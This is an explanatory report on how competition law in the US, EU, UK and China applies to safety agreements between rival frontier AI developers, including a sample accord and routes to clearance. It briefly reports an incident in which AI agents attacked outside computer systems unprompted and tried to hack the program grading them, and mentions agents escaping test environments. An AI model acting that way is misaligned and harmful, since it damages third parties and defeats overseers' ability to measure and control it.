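# Safety agreements between rival AI developers under US, EU, UK and Chinese competition law

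## What AI developers want to agree on, and what competition law forbids

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rival companies may agree among themselves. Its main target is the horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors. The clearest cases are cartels, in which rivals jointly fix a price, divide up customers or hold back supply so that buyers pay more. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of the day, said publicly that they wanted to coordinate on safety. Some of what they have in mind looks harmless to competition, but some of it, above all an agreement to hold models back, has the outward form of a cartel.

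Lawyers disagree about how much that form should matter. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the contributing antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption for AI safety but saw value in guidance from the agencies. The EU, the UK and China also apply their own competition rules to foreign companies whose conduct affects their markets.

### Why no developer wants to slow down alone

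Suppose three developers have models of about equal strength, and each would rather see all three spend two more months on safety than see nobody do so. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other two, and the public is hardly safer because two equally powerful models still come out on schedule. Each developer therefore decides not to wait, even though all three would have preferred to wait together. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described AI safety as a collective-action problem of this kind in a 2019 paper on cooperation between developers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) bases the case for a coordinated pause on the same problem. A coordinated pause is an agreement among developers to delay or stop training, releasing or deploying models under stated conditions.

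Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint one. If the least cautious developers used the pause to catch up, everyone could be less safe. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Developers face two obstacles, which call for different agreements. A developer may be willing to wait if its rivals wait too, and lack only the assurance that they will. Verification provides that assurance. Or a developer may prefer to carry on even after its rivals have stopped, because whoever continues in secret could inherit the lead, an incentive that Anthropic calls enormous. Verification then only exposes the cheating, so the agreement also needs binding duties and some consequence for breaking them, which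 are the features that make a pact look most like a cartel.

It is unclear whether developers would pause if they could do it together. Felstead points to the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused, which Felstead attributes to each lab's doubt that the others would follow. That may be part of the reason, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. A developer that sees no point in a pause won't join one, even if it trusts its rivals. Amodei changed his mind because of the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors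 and a serious incident at OpenAI in 2026.

Competition may also achieve some of what a safety agreement is meant to achieve, if customers and recruits prefer careful developers. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) says AI companies already compete on responsible development, and Amodei has long spoken of a "race to the top". By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought this was enough. His September essay argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A safety researcher would read that phrase as the solution to the collective-action problem, but a competition lawyer will read it as a description of the harm, because the participants no longer risk losing customers to each other.

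### Pauses, tests and warnings

Hua and Belfield examined fourteen proposals for cooperation between AI companies. One was a "windfall clause", under which a company would give up a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. Another was OpenAI's promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-minded rival that came close to building highly advanced AI. The commitments under discussion in 2026 are more modest and concern pauses, common tests and the sharing of information about risks.

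A pause can mean anything from a complete moratorium to a slower schedule. Amodei calls for "pacing", which he distinguishes from halting. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Anthropic writes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have the most developed proposal, which Felstead summarises. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and work resumes once the model meets predefined safety thresholds. In the loosest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In an intermediate version, each developer contracts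 separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. In a stricter version, the developers bind themselves to one another by contract.

An evaluation standard is a shared procedure and pass mark for testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities or adequate safeguards. Without one, each company means something different when it says its model passed its safety tests, and outsiders cannot compare the results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, information sharing and the pooling of resources among the forms of cooperation that could reduce catastrophic risk. Developers could adopt a common test and publish their scores while remaining free to release any model they liked. The legal difficulty grows when a company must keep a product off the market if it fails the test.

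The incident that alarmed Amodei illustrates the case for sharing information. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei writes that milder incidents of the same sort had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A developer that hears of such a failure within days can look for the same fault in its own systems. But a useful warning may also reveal that a rival has a new model in training, roughly how strong it is, and that its launch will slip. Such details are commercially sensitive information, meaning non-public facts, such as prices, costs or release dates, that reduce rivals' uncertainty about each other's conduct.

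Some of the commitments also depend on others. An evaluation-triggered pause needs a test to trigger it and a way for the other developers to learn that a model has failed. Developers could adopt a common test or a warning system without agreeing to pause, but they could hardly adopt the pause without the other two.

### From the June essay to the November proposals

Anthropic published its essay on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American. In July Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a bill that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for labs that share threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 11 September an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, why he did not get into a room with the heads of the other labs and make a plan. "I think that will happen," he replied (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact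 with other AI companies*). The next day Amodei called on the industry to slow down and asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without legal risk. Altman quickly agreed about the pace and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He differed with Amodei on the waiver, writing on 14 September that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin (Constantin, 2026). His policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said that OpenAI had been engaging with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*). On 18 September four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an unlawful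 agreement to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). At the end of the month President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its message as "police yourselves". In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

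### What counts as an agreement, and which agreements the law condemns

In all four legal systems, the first question is whether the rivals have agreed on anything. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict or distort competition. The UK's Competition Act 1998 and China's Anti-Monopoly Law contain similar prohibitions. A company that decides on its own to delay a model breaks none of these rules. Constantin reports, for instance, that OpenAI now writes what Altman calls "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expects to raise capability significantly, which it can do without a rival's consent.

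An agreement does not need to be signed or written down, however. An understanding can be enough, and EU law has a separate term, "concerted practice", for coordination that stops short of a concluded agreement. Two developers that see the same danger and each decide to wait have acted independently. It is less clear whether they have done so when one announces that it will wait if the others do, and the others announce that they will. Anthropic's June statement was conditional in this way. Amodei's September plan separates independent action from coordination. Anthropic took the first step, embedded evaluators, alone. The second step, common standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires coordination that Amodei calls "legally challenging".

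Once an agreement exists, its legal treatment depends heavily on its type. US courts treat some agreements between competitors as per se illegal, condemning them without examining their effects or justification. Experience has shown that these agreements almost always do harm, so a full inquiry into each would waste time. Examples are price fixing and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to limit what they make, develop or sell. Courts judge most other agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. EU and UK law similarly distinguish restrictions by object, which are harmful enough by nature that an authority need not prove their effects. For other agreements, the authority must show that they harm competition or are likely to. China's statute also lists the kinds of agreement between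 competitors that it forbids.

The systems differ on whether a restrictive agreement can be justified by its benefits. In the United States, an agreement found to be per se illegal cannot be saved by good motives. Even under the rule of reason, only benefits to competition count, and it is doubtful whether public safety is one of them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. The EU, the UK and China offer an individual exemption for restrictive agreements whose benefits meet listed conditions, and in principle even the most suspect types of agreement can qualify. Developers could therefore still defend in Brussels a pause that a US court had held per se illegal, though they would bear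 the burden of proof.

A restriction can also be lawful because a larger, legitimate collaboration needs it. Lawyers call this an ancillary restraint. For example, someone who sells a bakery may promise the buyer not to open another one across the street, since nobody would otherwise pay a fair price for the business. Developers who run a joint testing programme might try to defend a short hold on failed models as an ancillary restraint. They would have to show that the programme was worth having for its own sake and could not work without the hold.

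### Who enforces the rules

| | Enforcers | Maximum fine for a company | Can private parties sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is higher | Yes, including class actions, for three times their loss |
| European Union | European Commission and national authorities | 10% of worldwide turnover | Yes, in national courts |
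| United Kingdom | Competition and Markets Authority | 10% of worldwide turnover | Yes, including collective claims |
| China | State Administration for Market Regulation | 10% of the previous year's sales, and up to five times as much in the gravest cases | Yes |

Hua and Belfield give the maximum European fine as a percentage of turnover, and Felstead describes the American mix of public and private enforcement. The other maximum fines come from the statutes, including the 2022 version of China's Anti-Monopoly Law. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $5 billion. The basic American fine is much smaller, but it is a criminal penalty, and the Sherman Act also allows prison sentences of up to ten years for individuals.

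Private claims can exceed any fine. Hua and Belfield cite a British claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers. It later settled for a small fraction of that, but companies cannot count on such an outcome. In the United States, state attorneys general and customers could sue over a safety agreement even if the Justice Department approved of it.

Uncertainty alone may therefore deter cooperation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, writes that frontier labs want to work together to prevent catastrophe but fear antitrust liability. A company's chief lawyer has to consider years of litigation as well as the chance of losing. The events of September suggest the fear has limits, since OpenAI talked to two of its main competitors for weeks without a waiver. But talks fall short of a binding promise to keep a product off the market,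 which is what a cautious lawyer would try to stop.

### The sample accord

Competition law is easier to apply to a specific text than to "safety cooperation" in general. The agreement below, called the sample accord, is invented and deliberately short. Its signatories are three developers that together hold most of the frontier market.

1. Each developer will test its new frontier models with one shared test protocol.
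2. Each developer will report any serious incident to the other two within 72 hours.
3. If a model fails the test, its developer will hold it for 60 days, and the other two will hold comparable models for the same period.

The first clause is an evaluation standard and the second is an exchange of information. The third is a coordinated pause, close to the formal version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

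Suppose that testing under the shared protocol shows that the first developer's new model can give effective help with a cyberattack on a power grid. Clause 3 delays that model's release for 60 days. It also delays the second developer's model, which is similarly strong but has passed the test and was due for release next week. The third developer has only a much weaker model ready, so it is unaffected. The second developer's customers must wait two more months for a model in which nobody has found a fault.

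There are reasonable grounds for making rivals wait too. A test can miss a dangerous capability, so one model's failure is some evidence that similar models are dangerous, even if they passed. And if only the failing developer had to wait, its rivals would gain two months of sales, which would give every developer a motive to test less rigorously. But making rivals wait is also the hardest part of the clause to defend because, as Felstead says of a similar design, one firm's failed evaluation suppresses another firm's output.

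A failed test triggers the pause, but the accord does not specify who decides whether two models are "comparable". If the three developers decide this among themselves, they will have to discuss unreleased products in some detail. The accord also does not specify whether "hold" covers training or only release. The pause ends after sixty days whether or not anyone has fixed the model, whereas Alaga and Schuett would let work resume only when the model meets the agreed thresholds. A competition authority can more easily accept a fixed period as limited, but such a period is harder to justify as necessary for safety because the developer may release the same dangerous model once it ends.

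A court might also have to decide whether the clauses form one agreement or three. On their own, the common test and the incident reports would probably require the court to examine their effects, but clause 3 looks like an output restriction. The developers would want to present clause 3 as an ancillary restraint, necessary to the testing programme, while an opponent would say that the testing programme exists to disguise clause 3.

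## The case for working within existing US law, with advance clearance from the agencies

Many American antitrust specialists think existing law can already handle something like the sample accord. Judges have spent more than a century distinguishing useful joint ventures from cartels, and under the rule of reason they can ask how long a restriction lasts and whether a milder one would have been enough. On this view, the common test would probably survive, but the hold on rivals' models would survive only if the developers could show that the testing programme needs it. The specialists see no reason to relax that requirement. They accept that company lawyers are nervous, but propose that federal agencies reassure the companies before they sign, which the agencies can do without a new law.

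### Experts who would refuse an exemption

The November 2026 panel of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, shows how specialists argue for this position. The panel includes senior enforcers from seven administrations, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). The Chamber asked them about the hard case, an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and whether existing principles are enough or the companies need "an exemption or guidance". The most common reply rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance.

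One expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation and asked the agencies for "prompt (!)" replies to companies seeking clearance. The expert added that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", and did not want a general exemption to help them do so. Another expected Congress to produce an incoherent one-size-fits-all rule. A third pointed out that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance when new technology makes it outdated, whereas Congress might pass a statute that soon becomes obsolete.

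The Chamber quoted only seven replies from experts, all anonymous. One of the seven also warned that *National Society of Professional Engineers* may bar courts from weighing a gain in safety against a loss of competition, which is the defense developers would offer for a slowdown. That expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, but an agency cannot change a Supreme Court holding and can only promise not to sue. That promise may be enough for shared tests, which are probably lawful anyway. Developers who agreed to a joint pause would be relying on the promise alone, because a court might hold the pause per se illegal.

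OpenAI has publicly taken a similar position. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver before coordinating with Anthropic and Google on safety, and cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Sam Altman also declined to wait for a waiver and argued that shared industry standards for misalignment and monitoring would lead to better outcomes, according to Constantin. The airline comparison supports the first two clauses of the sample accord fairly well, since US airlines pool safety data, largely through programmes that include the Federal Aviation Administration. But when a type of aircraft proves dangerous, the regulator grounds it, and airlines do not agree among themselves to stop flying similar planes.

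In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that frontier companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He bases this on several existing avenues, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court worried that the threat of criminal punishment would deter businesspeople from useful conduct close to the limits of the law. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) used that passage to argue that the agencies should declare collaboration on AI safety "not only allowed, but also expected", so long as the companies kept prices and business plans out of it.

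It is hard to tell how much useful work the fear has prevented. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that antitrust may have been the reason, but companies also have plenty of commercial reasons to keep unreleased models away from rivals. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites better evidence from an April 2026 Bloomberg report. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about outsiders who copy their models by harvesting the outputs, but were unsure how much the law let them share.

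### Business review letters

In a business review letter, the US Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. A federal regulation, 28 CFR 50.6, sets out the procedure. The three developers would write to the head of the Department's Antitrust Division, enclosing the accord, the test protocol and an account of anything they had agreed orally. The Division may refuse to consider the request. If it does consider it, it can demand more documents and make its own inquiries, for instance among customers, before stating its present intention or declining to state one. Only the companies that joined the request can rely on the answer. The Division publishes the request and its letter when it replies, and normally publishes the supporting documents within thirty days. A company can ask the Division to withhold material whose release would harm its business.

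A favourable letter mainly protects against criminal prosecution. The Division can later change its position, but according to the regulation it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared after full and true disclosure. That record will matter to executives, who could face up to ten years in prison. The Division could still bring a civil suit under later leadership.

Customers and state attorneys general can also still sue. In the consumers' class action of September 2026, *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs stress that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency compelled the companies' conduct, as Stan reports. A business review letter would answer neither point, because it would not create an exemption or require the conduct. The companies could show the letter to the judge as the federal enforcer's considered view, and it might persuade the judge, but it would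 not be binding.

The same complaint might make a lawyer afraid to request a business review, but that fear seems overdone. The plaintiffs treat Dario Amodei's call for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to proceed without one as proof of intent. A request for a business review could end up in a complaint too, especially since the file becomes public. Even so, a company that discloses its whole plan to the government and waits for an answer looks much less like a conspirator than one that announces the plan and goes ahead.

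Another reason to wait is that the Division reviews only proposed conduct. By mid-September OpenAI had been engaging with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. If the three had already agreed on anything and put it into practice by then, they can no longer submit it for clearance. Altman's choice to begin at once therefore conflicts somewhat with the advice of the experts who agree with him that no exemption is necessary.

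### What earlier letters allowed, and how long they took

The Division's letters on cybersecurity are the closest precedents for sharing safety information. In 2000 it cleared a programme of the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, for power companies to exchange information about cyber threats, including attacks as they happened. The participants agreed not to discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. In October 2014 the Division cleared TruSTAR, a platform on which companies could report cyberattacks anonymously and work on remedies together, again on condition that they did not share prices, costs or output levels.

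A report under clause 2 of the sample accord could follow that example if it described only the fault, such as a technique an agent had used to escape its test environment. A report that a rival's unreleased model has failed and will miss its launch date comes close to the future product innovation that the utilities promised not to discuss. But clause 3 cannot work without such a report, because the other two developers need to know when to stop.

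The COVID-19 pandemic showed how fast the agencies can move. On 24 March 2020 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. The first letter, on 4 April, allowed five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to work together with the federal government on getting protective equipment to hospitals. In July the Justice Department cleared a plan by six drug companies to exchange information about their capacity to manufacture antibody treatments, but not about prices.

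Those letters show that the agencies can act quickly, but the requests were easier to approve. The companies wanted to get more goods to more patients, and the government was asking them to do so. Developers seeking approval for clause 3 would want to supply less, at least for sixty days, and the administration has shown no wish for that. None of the four letters just described approved a promise by competitors to hold back a product.

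Non-emergency requests take months. The Division issued its letter on Avanci, a platform for licensing patents used in 5G-connected cars, in July 2020, about eight months after the request. Its 2015 letter to IEEE, an engineering standards body, took four months, and the Division revised its view in 2020 under new leadership. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, that length would quadruple during a wait as long as Avanci's.

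This matters less if the developers ask only once, because a letter on a standing accord would cover every model they later tested under it. But they would have to rewrite the protocol whenever models learned to pass the old test or acquired a new dangerous skill. The letter covers only the conduct the companies described, so a substantial change would put them outside it until the Division had reviewed the new version. The developers could reduce this problem by submitting a procedure for updating the test, with an independent body in charge, instead of a fixed list of questions.

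### FTC advisory opinions

The FTC offers advisory opinions under its own rules. A company describes the conduct it proposes and names the parties, since the FTC does not answer hypothetical questions. The commissioners themselves respond when the question is novel or of significant public interest, and leave other requests to the staff. They can later withdraw an opinion, but the FTC will not act against a company for what it did in good-faith reliance on that opinion, provided the company had told them everything and stops promptly once it learns of the withdrawal. On paper this is a firmer promise than the Justice Department's, which leaves the Division free to sue over past conduct too.

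The FTC may decline a request if an informed answer would require extensive investigation or testing. Almost any question about how dangerous an unreleased model is would require that, although the agency might still be able to judge the testing procedure. An FTC opinion also does not bind the Justice Department, which alone can prosecute, or states and private plaintiffs. Developers with time for only one application would probably apply to the Justice Department.

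### Registering a joint research venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, by contrast, limits what private plaintiffs can win. Congress passed it in 1984 to encourage joint research, then extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, even if its members never notify the government. If they do notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, instead of three times that amount.

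Notification is simple and requires no approval. Within 90 days of signing, the members tell the Justice Department and the FTC who they are and what the venture is for, and the government publishes a notice. Notification limits damages to the actual loss. If customers later proved that an over-broad testing venture had cost them $200 million, the developers would owe $200 million plus the customers' legal fees, instead of the $600 million they would owe without notification. The limit also applies to claims under state antitrust law and to suits by state attorneys general, so it covers litigants whom a business review letter does not bind. The developers could recover their own legal fees if a claim was frivolous.

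The Act's protection depends on what the venture does. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, since the Act covers experimentation, prototype testing, and the collection and exchange of research information. A jointly run testing laboratory easily falls within the Act, and incident reports would too if the developers exchanged them as part of the research. But the Act does not protect exchanges about prices, costs, marketing or distribution that the venture doesn't reasonably require, and a plaintiff could argue that this exclusion also covers launch dates.

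The Act does not protect clause 3. Felstead notes that it excludes agreements that restrict output. More specifically, it removes protection from most agreements restricting how a member markets or distributes its products, which covers a delayed release, and from most agreements restricting a member's other research and development, which would cover a halt in training. Even if "hold" in clause 3 applied only to release or only to training, one of these exclusions would still apply. The developers could register the testing venture and keep the Act's benefits for the tests, but a court would judge the pause under ordinary law, with triple damages available.

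### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 is the only one of these instruments that could protect a pause itself. It gives companies a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims, including those under state law, when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved.

The President, or an official with delegated power, must first find conditions that may pose a direct threat to the national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes the protection of critical infrastructure, so the sample accord's example, a model that can help to attack a power grid, would be a good candidate. A federal agency then convenes the companies under rules that the Attorney General has approved. A federal official chairs the meetings and keeps a transcript, and antitrust officials can attend.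 Before the agreement takes effect, the sponsoring official must certify that it is necessary, and the Attorney General must find in writing that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it.

A developer that was later sued would have to prove that it had followed the rules and stayed within the agreement's terms. It would lose the defence if the plaintiff showed that it had acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. These conditions are demanding, but the defence overcomes the most serious objections to the other instruments. It applies in private and state suits, does not depend on the Justice Department's continued goodwill towards past conduct, and would not require a court to accept safety as a benefit to competition.

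The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the procedure in 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. It held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect in August. The government has also long had such agreements with shipping companies so that it can use their vessels in a crisis. All of these agreements aimed to secure supply. The text of section 708 does not limit agreements to that aim, but an agreement to withhold a product would be a new use, and opponents would surely challenge the official findings behind it.

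The larger obstacle is political, because developers cannot start the process by themselves. Claims Journal reported that President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" in September 2026, so his administration is unlikely to find that unpaced AI development threatens the national defence. A narrower agreement on cyberattacks or the theft of models might have a better chance. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against foreign campaigns to copy American models.

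### The withdrawn guidelines and the 2026 inquiry

Most companies never request individual clearance and instead rely on their lawyers' reading of the agencies' general guidance. For 24 years the main text was the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies analysed joint ventures and set out "safety zones" in which they would normally not intervene. The general zone covered collaborations whose participants held no more than 20% of any affected market. A second zone covered joint research where at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it.

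The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. They considered the text outdated, partly because it did not address fast-changing technologies such as AI. They also objected that the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. ICLE answers that the zones were never presented as changing the law and only showed companies where the agencies were unlikely to spend their resources. FTC commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, dissented. Holyoak warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark".

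On 23 February 2026 the DOJ and FTC opened a public inquiry into new guidance (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026). Officials said they planned to issue new guidelines (Perlman, *FTC, DOJ Mulling New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines*, 2026). The agencies asked which new technologies and business models needed guidance, and gave algorithmic pricing and data sharing as examples (Mondaq, *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*). Several commenters replied that AI safety needed guidance.

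The most direct request came from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, which asked for a safe harbour for collaboration on AI safety and security. This would cover cybersecurity as well as problems such as hallucination and "model drift", in which a system's behaviour changes over time. The Institute pointed out that some antitrust experts already suspected Project Glasswing of breaking the Sherman Act. In that safety project, Anthropic gave a powerful model to selected technology companies so that they could repair their software. The Institute also quoted Anthropic's 2023 request for guidance on "permissible AI industry safety coordination". That request was for an explanation of the existing law, but by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wanted a waiver from it.

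The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, proposed that the agencies ordinarily apply the rule of reason to coordination on standards and safety testing and protect it with safe harbours where appropriate. ICLE asked the agencies to restore the 20% zone, add a 25% zone for joint research, and protect the sharing of cyber-threat intelligence and AI training data.

These proposals would give the signatories of the sample accord limited help. Three developers that together hold most of the frontier market are far above the market-share limits of 20% or 25%, so only a safe harbour defined by subject would cover them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute proposes one, but with the conditions that Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, suggested to the inquiry. Abbott would deny protection to "naked" agreements on output, which serve no wider collaboration,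 and to exchanges of competitively sensitive information that the collaboration does not need. Clause 1 would qualify, as would a carefully written clause 2. Clause 3 would qualify only if the agencies accepted it as part of the testing programme, which is the question the developers wanted guidance to settle.

Felstead recommends that new guidelines describe the circumstances in which the agencies would analyse a pausing arrangement under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. Such an example would be more useful to developers than another market-share threshold, but courts could disregard the guidelines, and a later administration could withdraw them, as the Biden administration withdrew the previous ones.

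The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose experts mostly wanted the safe harbours back. No draft seems to have appeared since, and in November the Chamber's panel was still asking for guidance on AI safety.

### No known request for clearance

There is no public sign that any developer has submitted an AI safety agreement to either agency. In September 2026, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This suggests that the Justice Department had not received a detailed proposal, but a request could still be pending, because the Department publishes requests only when it responds to them.

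AI companies have instead approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The phrase implies that the leading companies want to keep newcomers out. Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of companies that request safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to limit development, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. But he opposed withdrawing the 2000 guidelines without a replacement and has said that businesses need predictability from enforcers. On this record, he would be more receptive to a request to run shared tests than to a request to delay products.

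Developers could submit the first two clauses of the accord to the agencies now and leave the third for later. A favourable letter would free them to build the tests and the warning system on which any pause depends, and a refusal would be strong evidence that existing law needs changing. Until someone asks, neither the experts who think the present system is adequate nor the companies that fear it can know how the agencies would respond.

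## The case for a statutory exemption

No developer seems to have asked either agency for clearance. Felstead suggests this is because the Justice Department may decline to state its intentions, so asking could draw its attention without gaining the developers any protection. A statutory exemption, an act of Congress that takes defined conduct outside the antitrust laws, would remove that risk. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest and most durable solution. On 23 July 2026 Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced such a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Its supporters talk mostly about Chinese espionage, but it would also protect coordinated pauses.

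### How fear of antitrust law deters cooperation

Tim Schnabel, president of the Law Reform Institute, and the antitrust scholar Dan Crane argued for the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published by Just Security in August 2026. They start with a researcher who discovers a flaw that probably affects other companies' models. The researcher ought to contact a counterpart at a rival before anyone exploits it. But whether the contact is lawful depends on its details, so a company lawyer has to review it, and a busy researcher may not bother to ask. Start-ups have fewer lawyers and may find this even harder.

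The best evidence for an exemption comes from Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meserole testified that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, the copying of a model by harvesting its outputs, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Each of these companies loses money when someone copies its models, so commercial rivalry is a poor explanation for their reluctance to talk. Rivalry explains the absence of a joint pause much better, so the testimony proves little about whether antitrust law is preventing one.

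The other evidence that competition law deters cooperation is weaker. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI predicted that company lawyers would allow little contact between ordinary employees of rival developers. Schnabel and Crane add that employees often blame their lawyers in off-the-record meetings. Anthropic's own requests for guidance also support the claim. ICLE observes that the harm lies mainly in collaborations that never happen, which is probably right but makes the claim hard to test. Companies also have an interest in blaming the law when they did not much want to cooperate. Schnabel and Crane accept that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also play a part. They are not neutral either, since the Law Reform Institute advised the bill's sponsors.

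### What guidance and clearance cannot do

Schnabel and Crane would welcome guidance from the agencies as a first step, but like a business review letter, it would leave private plaintiffs and states free to sue. They cite the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats, which left enough doubt that Congress passed an exemption, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 20 months later. They also consider individual clearance too slow for a flaw that needs attention within days.

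Registering a joint research venture has another weakness. Felstead points out that the registration statute guarantees the rule of reason only to those making or performing a contract. Two researchers who compare notes on a dangerous behaviour may have no contract, in which case the guarantee would not cover them.

These arguments show that developers lack certainty about the law, not that it forbids what they want to do. Felstead concedes that most safety cooperation, including cross-testing and incident reports, is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. For that kind of cooperation, an exemption would mostly confirm existing law, much as Schnabel and Crane think the 2015 cybersecurity statute did. But the bill would also legalize a coordinated pause, which a court might now hold per se illegal, and the 2015 statute offers little precedent for that.

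Schnabel and Crane therefore need separate reasons for protecting delays, and they choose cases where a delay is easy to defend. A recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. Three developers might each be willing to give the government 90 days, but only if the others do the same. Their agreement would delay each release by two more months and would look like an output restriction, even though its purpose is to let officials examine the models.

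Their other example is a staged release such as Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to selected partners. If a rival sells a comparable model to everyone, foreign developers can copy that model instead. A staged release may therefore work only if the leading developers adopt it together. Both examples are easier to defend than an open-ended halt to training, which the bill would also cover.

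### The six covered risks

The exemption applies only to cooperation on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The Senate bill defines this as the potential for AI to do any of the following:

1. fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or be developed by them, in a way that significantly threatens US national security
2. substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
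3. disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause a loss of control over it, with a likely significant impact on security or on public health or safety
4. substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system for which they are responsible
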